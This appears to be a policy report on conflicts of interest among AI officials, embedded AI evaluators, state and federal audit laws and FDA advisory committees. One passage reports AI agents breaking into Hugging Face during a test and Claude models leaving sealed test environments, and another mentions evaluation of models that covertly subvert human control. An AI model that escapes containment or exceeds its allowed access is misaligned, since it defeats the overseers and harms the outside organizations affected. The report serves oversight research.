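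Burns had few good alternatives to giving up the stock. Anthropic was a private company in April, so the $15,000 exemption did not apply. Recusal would have seriously limited him as CAISI director by keeping him out of matters that affected one of the leading labs. A waiver would have required a finding that his stake was not substantial. Ball's account is therefore consistent with Burns's incentives, but giving up the stock did not address the objection that he had worked for Anthropic.

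Fall resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting head, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

### Ian Hogarth

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-founder of the venture capital firm Plural, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. The Taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models much as CAISI does. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government acknowledged his potential conflicts of interest and promised that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

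Hogarth agreed the terms with the Permanent Secretary, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that were directly within the Taskforce's scope, in Anthropic; Conjecture, which works on AI safety; Lakera, which protects AI systems from attack; and Stability AI, which makes image generators. He sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI firm now owned by Accenture, although the department considered it outside the scope.

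He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from them. The register does not explain how the arrangements work or what the stake was worth.

The most unusual term was the sale price, which the department calculated as of the month he became chair, not the month he sold, so that he would not benefit from anything that happened while he held the post. If a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £250,000 when he found a buyer, he would receive £100,000. This let him start work before the sales were complete, but it also meant that a buyer could get shares for less than they were worth.

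A contractor could use a similar method for an employee who cannot yet sell her lab shares. Judith might agree, before seeing any test results, to give away anything she later received for her shares above their current price. She could then gain nothing by favoring Lab A, but she could still lose money if it did badly, unless someone had promised to buy her shares at the old price. Hogarth's terms would have protected him from such a loss only if his buyers were willing to pay more than the shares were then worth.

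Hogarth also had to stay out of government purchasing decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and he could not share nonpublic information with his outside businesses. He remained a general partner at Plural but agreed to recuse himself from its decisions to invest in or sell companies directly within the Institute's scope. He could keep a small, passive share in a collective fund that owned such companies.

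This depended heavily on what the department considered "within scope". A company that seemed irrelevant to a new taskforce in 2023 might have mattered to an established institute two years later. The government promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work changed, but the register does not include their results.

### David Sacks

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with many technology investments, and continued to work there while serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. As an unpaid special government employee, he was subject to 18 U.S.C. 208 but could not get a certificate of divestiture to postpone tax on the investments he sold.

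Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own. If half of that $85 million was profit, he would have owed about $8.5 million in tax at a 20 percent rate. Axios (2025) reported in June that he was also selling his stakes in major AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

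#### What the waivers covered

The White House gave Sacks two waivers for his remaining holdings. White House counsel David Warrington signed the first, for crypto, on 5 March 2025. The Lever quoted its central passage, which waived conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Such matters, which include regulations, affect a whole industry. The quoted passage does not cover a contract with one company in which he had invested, because that would be a matter involving specific parties.

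Reports give different dates for the AI waiver. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) dates both waivers to March, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates the AI waiver to June. The White House probably signed it in March and published it in June, because Axios described a memo that had just appeared online.

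According to the Times, the waivers gave the same reasoning, that Sacks was selling or had already sold most of his crypto and AI assets and that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his government service. This language closely follows the statute.

The statute does not specify what an official should compare the interest with. If the official considers the interest as a share of the person's wealth, a rich investor can keep a stake that a researcher could not. A $500,000 holding is half a percent of a $100 million fortune, but it may be most of what a former lab employee owns. The investor is probably less tempted by that holding, but this may not reassure the public much.

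#### Criticism and defense

Critics doubted that the remaining interests were small. Michigan Public (2025) reported, based on public documents, that Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. That count does not measure how much Sacks himself stood to gain from any one of them. Kathleen Clark, an expert in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous and objective analysis. She had earlier described the crypto waiver as graft.

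A letter to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee, made the narrower and easier-to-assess complaint that Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public, so nobody outside the government could check the facts the crypto waiver relied on. The Lever also noted that Trump had fired the Senate-confirmed director of OGE a month before that waiver.

In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other lawmakers asked whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days allowed for special government employees (Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). Any day on which he did more than trivial work would count toward the limit. These employees are subject to looser ethics rules because their service is meant to be temporary. For example, a private company may pay them for time they spend working for the government.

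The main defense of Sacks is that he followed the procedure Congress created. He sold large holdings, disclosed the remainder to the White House and received a written waiver. Special government employees often receive such waivers, and Axios credited him with taking steps to reduce the risk of a conflict. This reasonably answers a claim that he broke the law. It does not show whether the White House judged his interests correctly, and outsiders could not check that without his disclosure report.

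Sacks gave up the White House role in March 2026. In July the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by a campaign group, listed him as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

### Comparing the three

| | Burns | Hogarth | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main remedy | Gave up Anthropic stock, according to Ball | Sold four AI stakes, with recusal and no gain from a fifth | Sold some holdings and received waivers for others |
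| Cost to the person | Stock of unknown value, a move and the job | Any rise in price after June 2023 | Tax and any later gains on what he sold |
| Public record of the terms | None in the reports of his removal | Register naming the AI companies, without amounts | Waivers, but no public disclosure report |
| Main criticism | His ties to Anthropic | Depends on what counted as in scope | Size and number of the interests he kept |

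The officials who gave up the most money were not reliably the most trusted. Burns seems to have done what a strict ethics official would ask, yet White House officials still objected to his old employer. Sacks kept many more investments and served for over a year. The comparison is imperfect because Burns was to run a testing center while Sacks advised on policy. Even so, a lab researcher considering a federal job might reasonably conclude from these cases that giving up equity is not worth it.

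The effect on the public is harder to judge because most of the evidence is statements by critics and officials, some with political motives. But Hogarth's arrangement is the easiest for an outsider to assess, because the register lists the companies, what he did with each and how the department set the price. The waivers for Sacks contain a legal conclusion, but critics could not verify the facts behind it.

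Britain's approach has not prevented later disputes. Matt Clifford took a senior job at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. The government defended the arrangement by pointing to safeguards. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what the safeguards were. Clifford resigned in September but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Selling shares would not have resolved this conflict, because he was working for both the lab and the public agency.

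## Independent and embedded evaluators in 2026: their own rules and the new audit laws

Unlike Hogarth and Sacks, the staff of METR, Apollo Research and other independent evaluators generally do not have to account to a government for their investments. No agency buys their work, so neither clause 52.203-16 nor the criminal statute on federal employees' finances applies to them. Whether they may own a lab's stock depends on their employer's policy and on the conditions the lab sets before it gives them access. These private rules became much more important in the second half of 2026, when the labs began to rely on outside evaluators to reassure the public.

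### From the summer incidents to embedded evaluation

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems from supposedly sealed test environments, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

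METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the OpenAI incident. Reuters reported in October that they planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback but stood by their findings. OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information from the report.

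They also disclosed that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. An evaluator with no investments could have the same worry.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. According to NPR, the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters reported that the accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so each company is largely free to decide which evaluators are independent enough.

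CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic is directly paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's Faculty, because of the work's "importance and urgency", although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funds.

The negotiations were mostly about publication. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both labs wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work inside the company.

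METR's team at Anthropic has six members, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

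Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.

OpenAI signed agreements with its own four evaluators on 16 November. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the company had retreated from Altman's stronger September pledge. He pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said no standards yet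 exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The arrangements differ considerably:

| Lab | Evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Broad risk assessment | Narrow redactions; no access to model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
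| Anthropic | Faculty | Safeguards, and whether models behave as intended | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what staff say, unless it can establish the facts itself |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
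| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Embedded evaluators make some of the choices that are hardest to check. For example, six Apollo staff have four months to investigate whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They have to decide which training records to read and when to stop looking. A colleague cannot easily rerun that work, as she could a multiple-choice test, and most outsiders will never see the evidence. The evaluators' personal interests therefore matter more than they would in a public benchmark.

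### Staff who hold lab stock

Anthropic has published the simplest rule. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and explains that "they shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". This is stricter than Subpart 3.11 in one respect, because the sentence contains no allowance for small holdings or special cases, whereas a federal contractor can decide that a holding is de minimis or ask the agency for an exception.

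It is less clear whom the sentence binds. "They" refers to evaluators, which could mean organizations, their staff, or both. The same requirement also rules out financial or operational dependence on the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), a French news report. Operational dependence applies to organizations, which suggests that Anthropic was thinking at least partly about METR or Faculty as a whole. But a rule against equity would achieve little if an evaluation team could consist entirely of shareholders, so the sensible reading includes the staff.

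Even on that reading, the rule would need more detail before a compliance officer could apply it. An evaluator may own a tiny part of a listed lab through an index fund without choosing to. The FAR excludes diversified mutual funds for this reason, and Anthropic would probably not object to them either. A more serious omission is that Anthropic's sentence does not mention family, whereas Subpart 3.11 treats the holdings of close relatives as a possible conflict.

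The rule also does not cover stock in a competitor. Suppose Judith joins a team embedded at Lab B while holding her $800,000 in Lab A options. She satisfies the rule because she holds no equity in Lab B. But she might gain if her report delays Lab B's next model, and she will also learn when Lab B plans to release it. Subpart 3.11, by contrast, is broad enough to cover a stake in a rival.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organization from taking part in evaluations of that organization. The rule clearly applies to individuals, and "financial interest" is broader than "equity", since it could include a debt or a consulting fee. Someone with OpenAI options could work on Apollo's other projects but could not join its team now at OpenAI.

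The rule does not specify who does the considering, what staff have to disclose or how small an interest can be before it stops counting. Apollo says its published rules are some of the details of an internal policy, and the full policy may answer these questions. Like Anthropic's criterion, the published version covers the organization under evaluation but not its rivals, so it would also allow Judith to work at Lab B.

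METR is more flexible. On its website, it commits to mitigating conflicts "where possible" and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. It told NPR that its recently established conflict policy balances the skills a project needs against potential bias. In effect, METR can grant its own staff a kind of waiver, whereas a government contractor has to ask the agency for one.

METR's approach has one advantage over the federal system because it makes conflicts public, while an employee's disclosure under Subpart 3.11 goes only to her employer. A reader of a METR report can learn that a conflict exists and discount the findings. But readers can't judge how much to discount them when METR discloses only that some people on a project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. That description could cover a friendship between two junior researchers or a marriage to the executive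 whose safety claims METR is checking. Naming the people would invade their privacy, but METR could describe the type of relationship and the evaluator's role without naming them.

These rules concern different things, as a comparison shows:

| | The organization's money | An individual's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's criteria | No financial or operational dependence on the company | No equity in the company; unclear whether this binds individuals |
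| Apollo Research | Market-rate payment allowed, but not if it depends on the result; no other grants or investments from clients | Recusal from evaluating an organization in which the person has a financial interest |
| METR | No payment from AI companies and no donations from frontier lab employees; free computing access allowed | Mitigation where possible and public disclosure of what remains |

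#### Former jobs and future jobs

None of these published rules bars a former lab employee from evaluating her old employer once she no longer holds its stock. The FAR likewise does not list a past job as a source of conflict. Anthropic lists expertise as its first requirement, and people who have trained frontier models are among the most likely to have it. But even after selling her stock, a researcher may still want to defend safety methods she helped design.

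The prospect of a job at the lab is a stronger financial conflict, and easy to overlook. An embedded evaluator spends months beside the people who could hire her. Suppose the lab's head of research tells her in the second month that he would like her to apply when the project ends, and that researchers at her level receive $600,000 in stock over four years. She owns no stock in the lab, so she complies with a ban on equity, but she has a good reason not to annoy him. Subpart 3.11 would treat her as having a conflict once she sought the job or started negotiating for it. Apollo could treat the negotiation as a financial interest, although its published rule does not mention jobs.

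A lab could promise not to recruit evaluators for, say, a year after they leave. The lab would lose a few potential employees, and the evaluators would lose a job option that many of their peers have, so they would probably want more pay in return. METR already advertises base salaries competitive with top AI labs on its *Careers* page, but as a nonprofit it has no stock to offer, and stock can be a large part of a lab researcher's pay.

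Someone can also be biased against a lab. In October OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC. Someone in that position who joined an evaluator might have both vested OpenAI stock and a grievance against the company. The stock would give her a reason to be lenient and the grievance a reason to be harsh, and her new employer could not safely assume that the two would cancel out.

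#### Who can check

Because a private company keeps records of its shareholders and option holders, the lab could check a proposed team's declarations about its stock in a few minutes. In many cases, OpenAI already approves each member of the assessors' teams and could easily do this check at the same time. The evaluator's employer has no such records and would otherwise have to rely on what its staff report.

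But such a check would not reveal shares in other labs, and might miss a spouse's shares held under another name. It becomes less reliable after a lab goes public, because brokers usually hold public investors' shares in the brokers' names. A lab that vets its own evaluators could also reject people it considers too critical and give no reason. A better arrangement would let the lab confirm only whether a person on the team owns its stock and leave the decision to the evaluator's employer.

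According to Clubic, Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it conceded that the comparison is imperfect. The rules on personal finances differ greatly between the two. Government bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank did not choose, and the federal criminal statute on financial interests applies to them. METR's staff at Anthropic work under a contract with the company they are examining, and a false statement about their shares would normally be a matter for their employer or a civil court.

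### The organizations' money

Most of the public argument about evaluators' independence is about where their organizations get their money, and METR and Apollo chose nearly opposite policies. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier lab employees or at their direction. Apollo thinks evaluators should receive a fair market price for their work, at least until the field finds a better way to fund it, and should refuse any payment that depends on the result.

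Both policies have drawbacks. A client can stop buying evaluations from Apollo if it dislikes the results, even if no single payment depends on them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask whether her business will "dry up" after an unfavorable report. METR does not have to worry about losing fees this way, but it has to raise its whole budget elsewhere and still needs the labs' cooperation. It also accepts free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a lab withdrew that access, METR would have to pay for it or do less.

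Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. In September a group of evaluators published an open letter proposing minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab, and should have control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton.

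Accenture's partnership clearly seems to breach the letter's condition on other business. But the condition covers only organizations, so METR would still meet it if one of its evaluators owned Anthropic stock.

The start-up Goodfire shows how the two kinds of conflict can overlap. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by Zvi Mowshowitz. Start-ups usually give their staff equity, and at that price a researcher with a tenth of one percent of Goodfire would have received about $5 million. If the companies reopened talks while she was evaluating OpenAI's models, her conflict would come from stock in her own employer. Anthropic's rule against equity would not cover that stock, even if OpenAI adopted the rule. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, but it does not rule out a later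 sale.

This type of conflict may become more common as investment in evaluators grows. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, raised $40 million in August. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo's published policy bars investments from organizations it evaluates, so a lab it evaluates cannot become a part-owner that way. The policy does not mention staff selling their own Apollo shares to a lab, though the company would probably control such sales.

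#### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Organizations that adopt it answer questions about how they did the work, including about conflicts of interest.

An evaluator can publish a project that falls short of the AEF-1 standard if it discloses the shortfall. SecureBio did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to five, but that SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment.

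Disclosure works fairly well for concrete facts such as time. Readers can see that four days is a fifth of 20 and treat the conclusions with caution. A disclosure that "one team member holds vested equity" is harder to use, because readers don't know whether that person chose the tests or only proofread the report. Evaluators would help readers more by listing each conflict next to the work that person did.

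METR helped write the standard, according to its *Careers* page, and the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce. Evaluators therefore set many of the terms by which the public judges them. They may be the only people who now know enough to do this, but outsiders writing a standard might ask harder questions about staff finances.

#### The claims about METR's donors

In September, the writer Kevin Bass claimed in a widely read post on X that METR depends on money connected to Anthropic. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he traced METR's funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Bass argued that Moskovitz's stake helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organizations that support METR. Protos did not verify the claim.

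Forbes estimated in November 2025 that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved about $500 million of Anthropic stock into a nonprofit. It later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

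The link between Anthropic's share price and a METR report is weak in several places. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds. A rise in Anthropic's value would not automatically produce a grant, and a grant would not make METR's staff richer unless METR raised their pay. By contrast, an evaluator who holds $800,000 in options can calculate what a favorable report might be worth to her.

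Bass's argument does expose a limit in METR's funding rule. The rule bars donations from frontier lab employees, but Moskovitz is an investor. On its face, the rule would let METR accept a gift from someone who owns billions of dollars of a lab's stock but has never worked there, while barring a small gift from one of the lab's employees. A rule based on the donor's financial interest in the lab would be more consistent. METR would also lose more donations under it, because many wealthy people who care about AI safety have invested in AI.

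The personal connections are indirect. A commenter quoted by Protos noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, who also helped found Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. A rule like Subpart 3.11 would count a spouse's stock if Karnofsky were doing the evaluation himself, but the marriage would not make a METR employee conflicted, because neither spouse works at METR. The ties between METR's own staff and lab employees are more relevant, and critics would have had trouble discovering them if METR had not disclosed them.

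METR has responded to doubts about its independence mainly by disclosing its ties and refusing the labs' money. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The money makes it easier for METR to do unpaid assessments, such as its review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was able to edit the summary of that review, and METR approved the final text.

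### Limits on working at two labs

Labs worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to competitors. In October Reuters reported two measures under discussion to prevent this. Lab employees might watch embedded teams while they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one lab might have to agree not to work at another at the same time.

The second measure would do little for impartiality, although it resembles a conflict-of-interest rule. It would apply to a person with no investments who tested two rival labs' models on the same day, but it would not stop someone from working at one lab while holding stock in another. Judith could work inside Lab B every day and keep her Lab A options, as long as she did no work for Lab A.

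An exclusive assignment could even make an evaluator less independent. An evaluator who works at three labs still has two projects if one lab ends her access, so she has less to lose by offending it than she would if she could work at only one. Exclusivity also keeps her from comparing labs' practices. Someone who has seen how two labs monitor their AI agents can tell readers that one of them is unusually careless, though confidentiality terms might stop her from naming the other.

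Labs can protect their secrets in ways that interfere less with evaluators' judgment. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the embedded METR team because evaluators may work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter to an assessment. According to Clubic, METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation is useful because METR also has an agreement with OpenAI and has fewer than 50 full-time staff to divide between the two labs.

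Separating the team solves an organizational problem, much as it did when BNY Mellon physically separated its bank rescue staff from its other asset managers, but it does not reveal what the six people on the team own. A lab that already requires each of them to sign a confidentiality agreement could easily add a declaration of stock in any frontier lab and of any job talks with one.

Confidentiality terms can also hide a conflict from readers. At least one contract between a lab and an evaluator, seen by Reuters, bars the publication of confidential information without the lab's consent. If a lab treated its list of shareholders as confidential, an evaluator might be unable to report that a colleague was on it. OpenAI would have difficulty defending such a redaction, because it has said that labs and assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts. A contract could prevent this problem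 by exempting the evaluators' own interests from its confidentiality terms.

### The audit laws

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, argues that evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue will be tempted to "start rubber-stamping stuff". In June 2025 Fathom proposed that governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The license would give evaluators some protection, because a lab that disliked one organization's findings could only switch to another licensed one.

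California adopted a version of this idea in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day he signed them. CNBC reported that lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia had also taken steps toward IVOs and that Massachusetts was considering independent safety evaluations more generally.

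In July, Representatives Lori Trahan (D-MA) and Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which Fathom helped draft. IVOs are one of its main provisions. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the sponsors that the company supported the IVO provision. Congress has not passed the bill.

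CNBC's account of these measures focuses on the organizations that would do the audits and does not mention what stock their staff may own. This is only weak evidence about the statutes, because news reports often omit such details. But legislators could easily omit them too, because under a licensing law the government deals with the organization that applies, and the obvious questions are about its owners, customers and income.

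Whether Judith could audit Lab A may depend on how the law defines an auditor. Suppose a statute barred "an auditor" from having a financial interest in a company it audits. If the statute defined an auditor as an organization, Judith's employer could register as long as it owned no Lab A stock, and Judith could lead the audit while holding $800,000 in options. If the definition included everyone who works on the audit, she could not take part. The law could instead require the organization to have a conflict policy but let it decide what the policy says. This would resemble Subpart 3.11 in that the employer would judge conflicts, but the policy would not necessarily include the FAR's list of interests.

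A law that covered individuals would also need someone to check that they comply. A regulator could ask for a certificate that no member of the audit team holds stock in the company, but the bank rescue suggests that this is not enough, because a firm can sign before it has checked. A state that already keeps a registry could require auditors to name the staff on each audit and keep their declarations for inspection. It could then ask the lab to confirm that none of those staff appear in its stock records, which would be much quicker than reviewing everyone's brokerage statements.

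The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that labs "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A legal requirement would help evaluators insist on more access. It would also increase demand for evaluation staff, and an organization short of people would find it harder to turn away an experienced researcher because she owns stock in a lab.

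A federal law could replace some of the state rules before they have had much effect. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would override much state law. If Congress passed such a bill without a rule on auditors' personal finances, it could prevent California from enforcing one.

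## Drug company interests: FDA advisory committees and the NIH sale order of 2005

Medicine has dealt with experts' conflicts of interest for much longer than AI has, and researchers have measured some of the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States, seeks advice from outside scientists, many of whom own drug company shares or consult for the companies. The FDA has mostly handled these conflicts through recusal and waivers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, told thousands of its own staff in 2005 to sell such shares.

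### How FDA screens its advisers

FDA has more than 30 advisory committees on subjects such as cancer drugs and medical devices. Members discuss the evidence for a product at public meetings and often vote on whether FDA should approve it. FDA makes the final decision, but it followed its advisers on prescription drugs in most cases from 2010 to 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

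Most FDA advisory committee members are special government employees, so the criminal statute on federal employees' financial conflicts of interest applies to them. Before a meeting, each member completes a form listing interests related to its topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), FDA staff rely entirely on what members report because they consider other sources unreliable or not directly relevant. A contractor that screens its staff under Subpart 3.11 has much the same problem with self-reporting, although at FDA the government reviews the forms.

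If a member has a conflict, FDA can recuse her, or it can grant a waiver if her interest is not substantial or the need for her expertise outweighs the potential conflict. FDA must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

FDA granted one of these waivers for a meeting in January 2025 about an injection for leg pain. The member owned stock in two competing companies, valued between $25,000 and $50,000. FDA decided that the meeting needed the member's expertise and that the stake was not substantial, partly because the two holdings came to less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate. The member must therefore have had more than $500,000 in such investments. Judith, the hypothetical evaluator with $800,000 in Lab A options, would need more than $16 million in such investments for her stake to fall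 below 5 percent.

FDA can also let a member take part despite an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with someone who has a stake in the result. It granted 123 of these authorizations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. It does not publish them, and its officials told GAO that federal ethics rules generally prevent it from doing so.

GAO's counts, which start in June 2018, show that recusals and waivers vary by field:

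| Committees | Invitations to members | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that review opioids (to May 2025) | 496 | 15 | 1 |
| Cancer drugs (to September 2024) | 673 | 57 | 24 |
| All 17 drug committees or meeting series outside the opioid group, including cancer (to September 2024) | 2,566 | 123 | 51 |

About 8 percent of invitations to the cancer committee ended in recusal, compared with 3 percent for the opioid committees. These figures probably understate how often conflicts keep experts away, because they leave out people the FDA never invited.

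Outsiders cannot easily judge whether FDA applies its tests consistently. FDA used to publish a ten-step method for assessing financial conflicts, but withdrew it in 2019 to update it. As of March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance, FDA had not published a replacement. GAO recommended that FDA set a timetable and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed.

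### Do financial interests predict votes?

Peter Lurie, a doctor at the consumer group Public Citizen, led the best-known early study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006). His team read the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Members and voting consultants declared conflicts in 28 percent of their appearances, but recusals amounted to only about 1 percent of committee members' appearances. Consulting was the most common tie, followed by investments, 30 percent of which were worth more than $25,000.

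The team took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about specific products and recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts. The result became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at eight and stayed the same at four, but the committee's overall verdict never changed.

They also compared the votes of individuals at the same meeting. Members with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. The link was stronger for ties to a competitor, at 20 percent, but there was no significant link for ties to the company that made the drug. Only 11 meetings were usable for that last comparison, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The researchers suggested that FDA might have screened out the worst conflicts with the drug's maker, or that any industry tie might indicate a generally favorable attitude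 to industry.

FDA's supporters saw the study as proof that its conflict policies were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Lurie disagreed, telling the newspaper that it was wrong to tolerate conflicts until they changed the overall outcome, and that nobody would accept this in a jury.

One meeting just outside the study period supports his concern. In 2005 a committee assessed the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, while the other members cast 56 percent of theirs for them. Without the votes of the members who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

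Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, later used a much larger sample. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions from 1997 to 2011. About 13 percent of people at the median meeting had a reported conflict, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher, the Milbank Memorial Fund.

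Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members without ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 60 percent chance of voting for a drug, the equivalent chances for these two groups would be 69 percent and 88 percent. Members who owned part of the sponsor, but no part of a competitor, also tended to vote more favorably.

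Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

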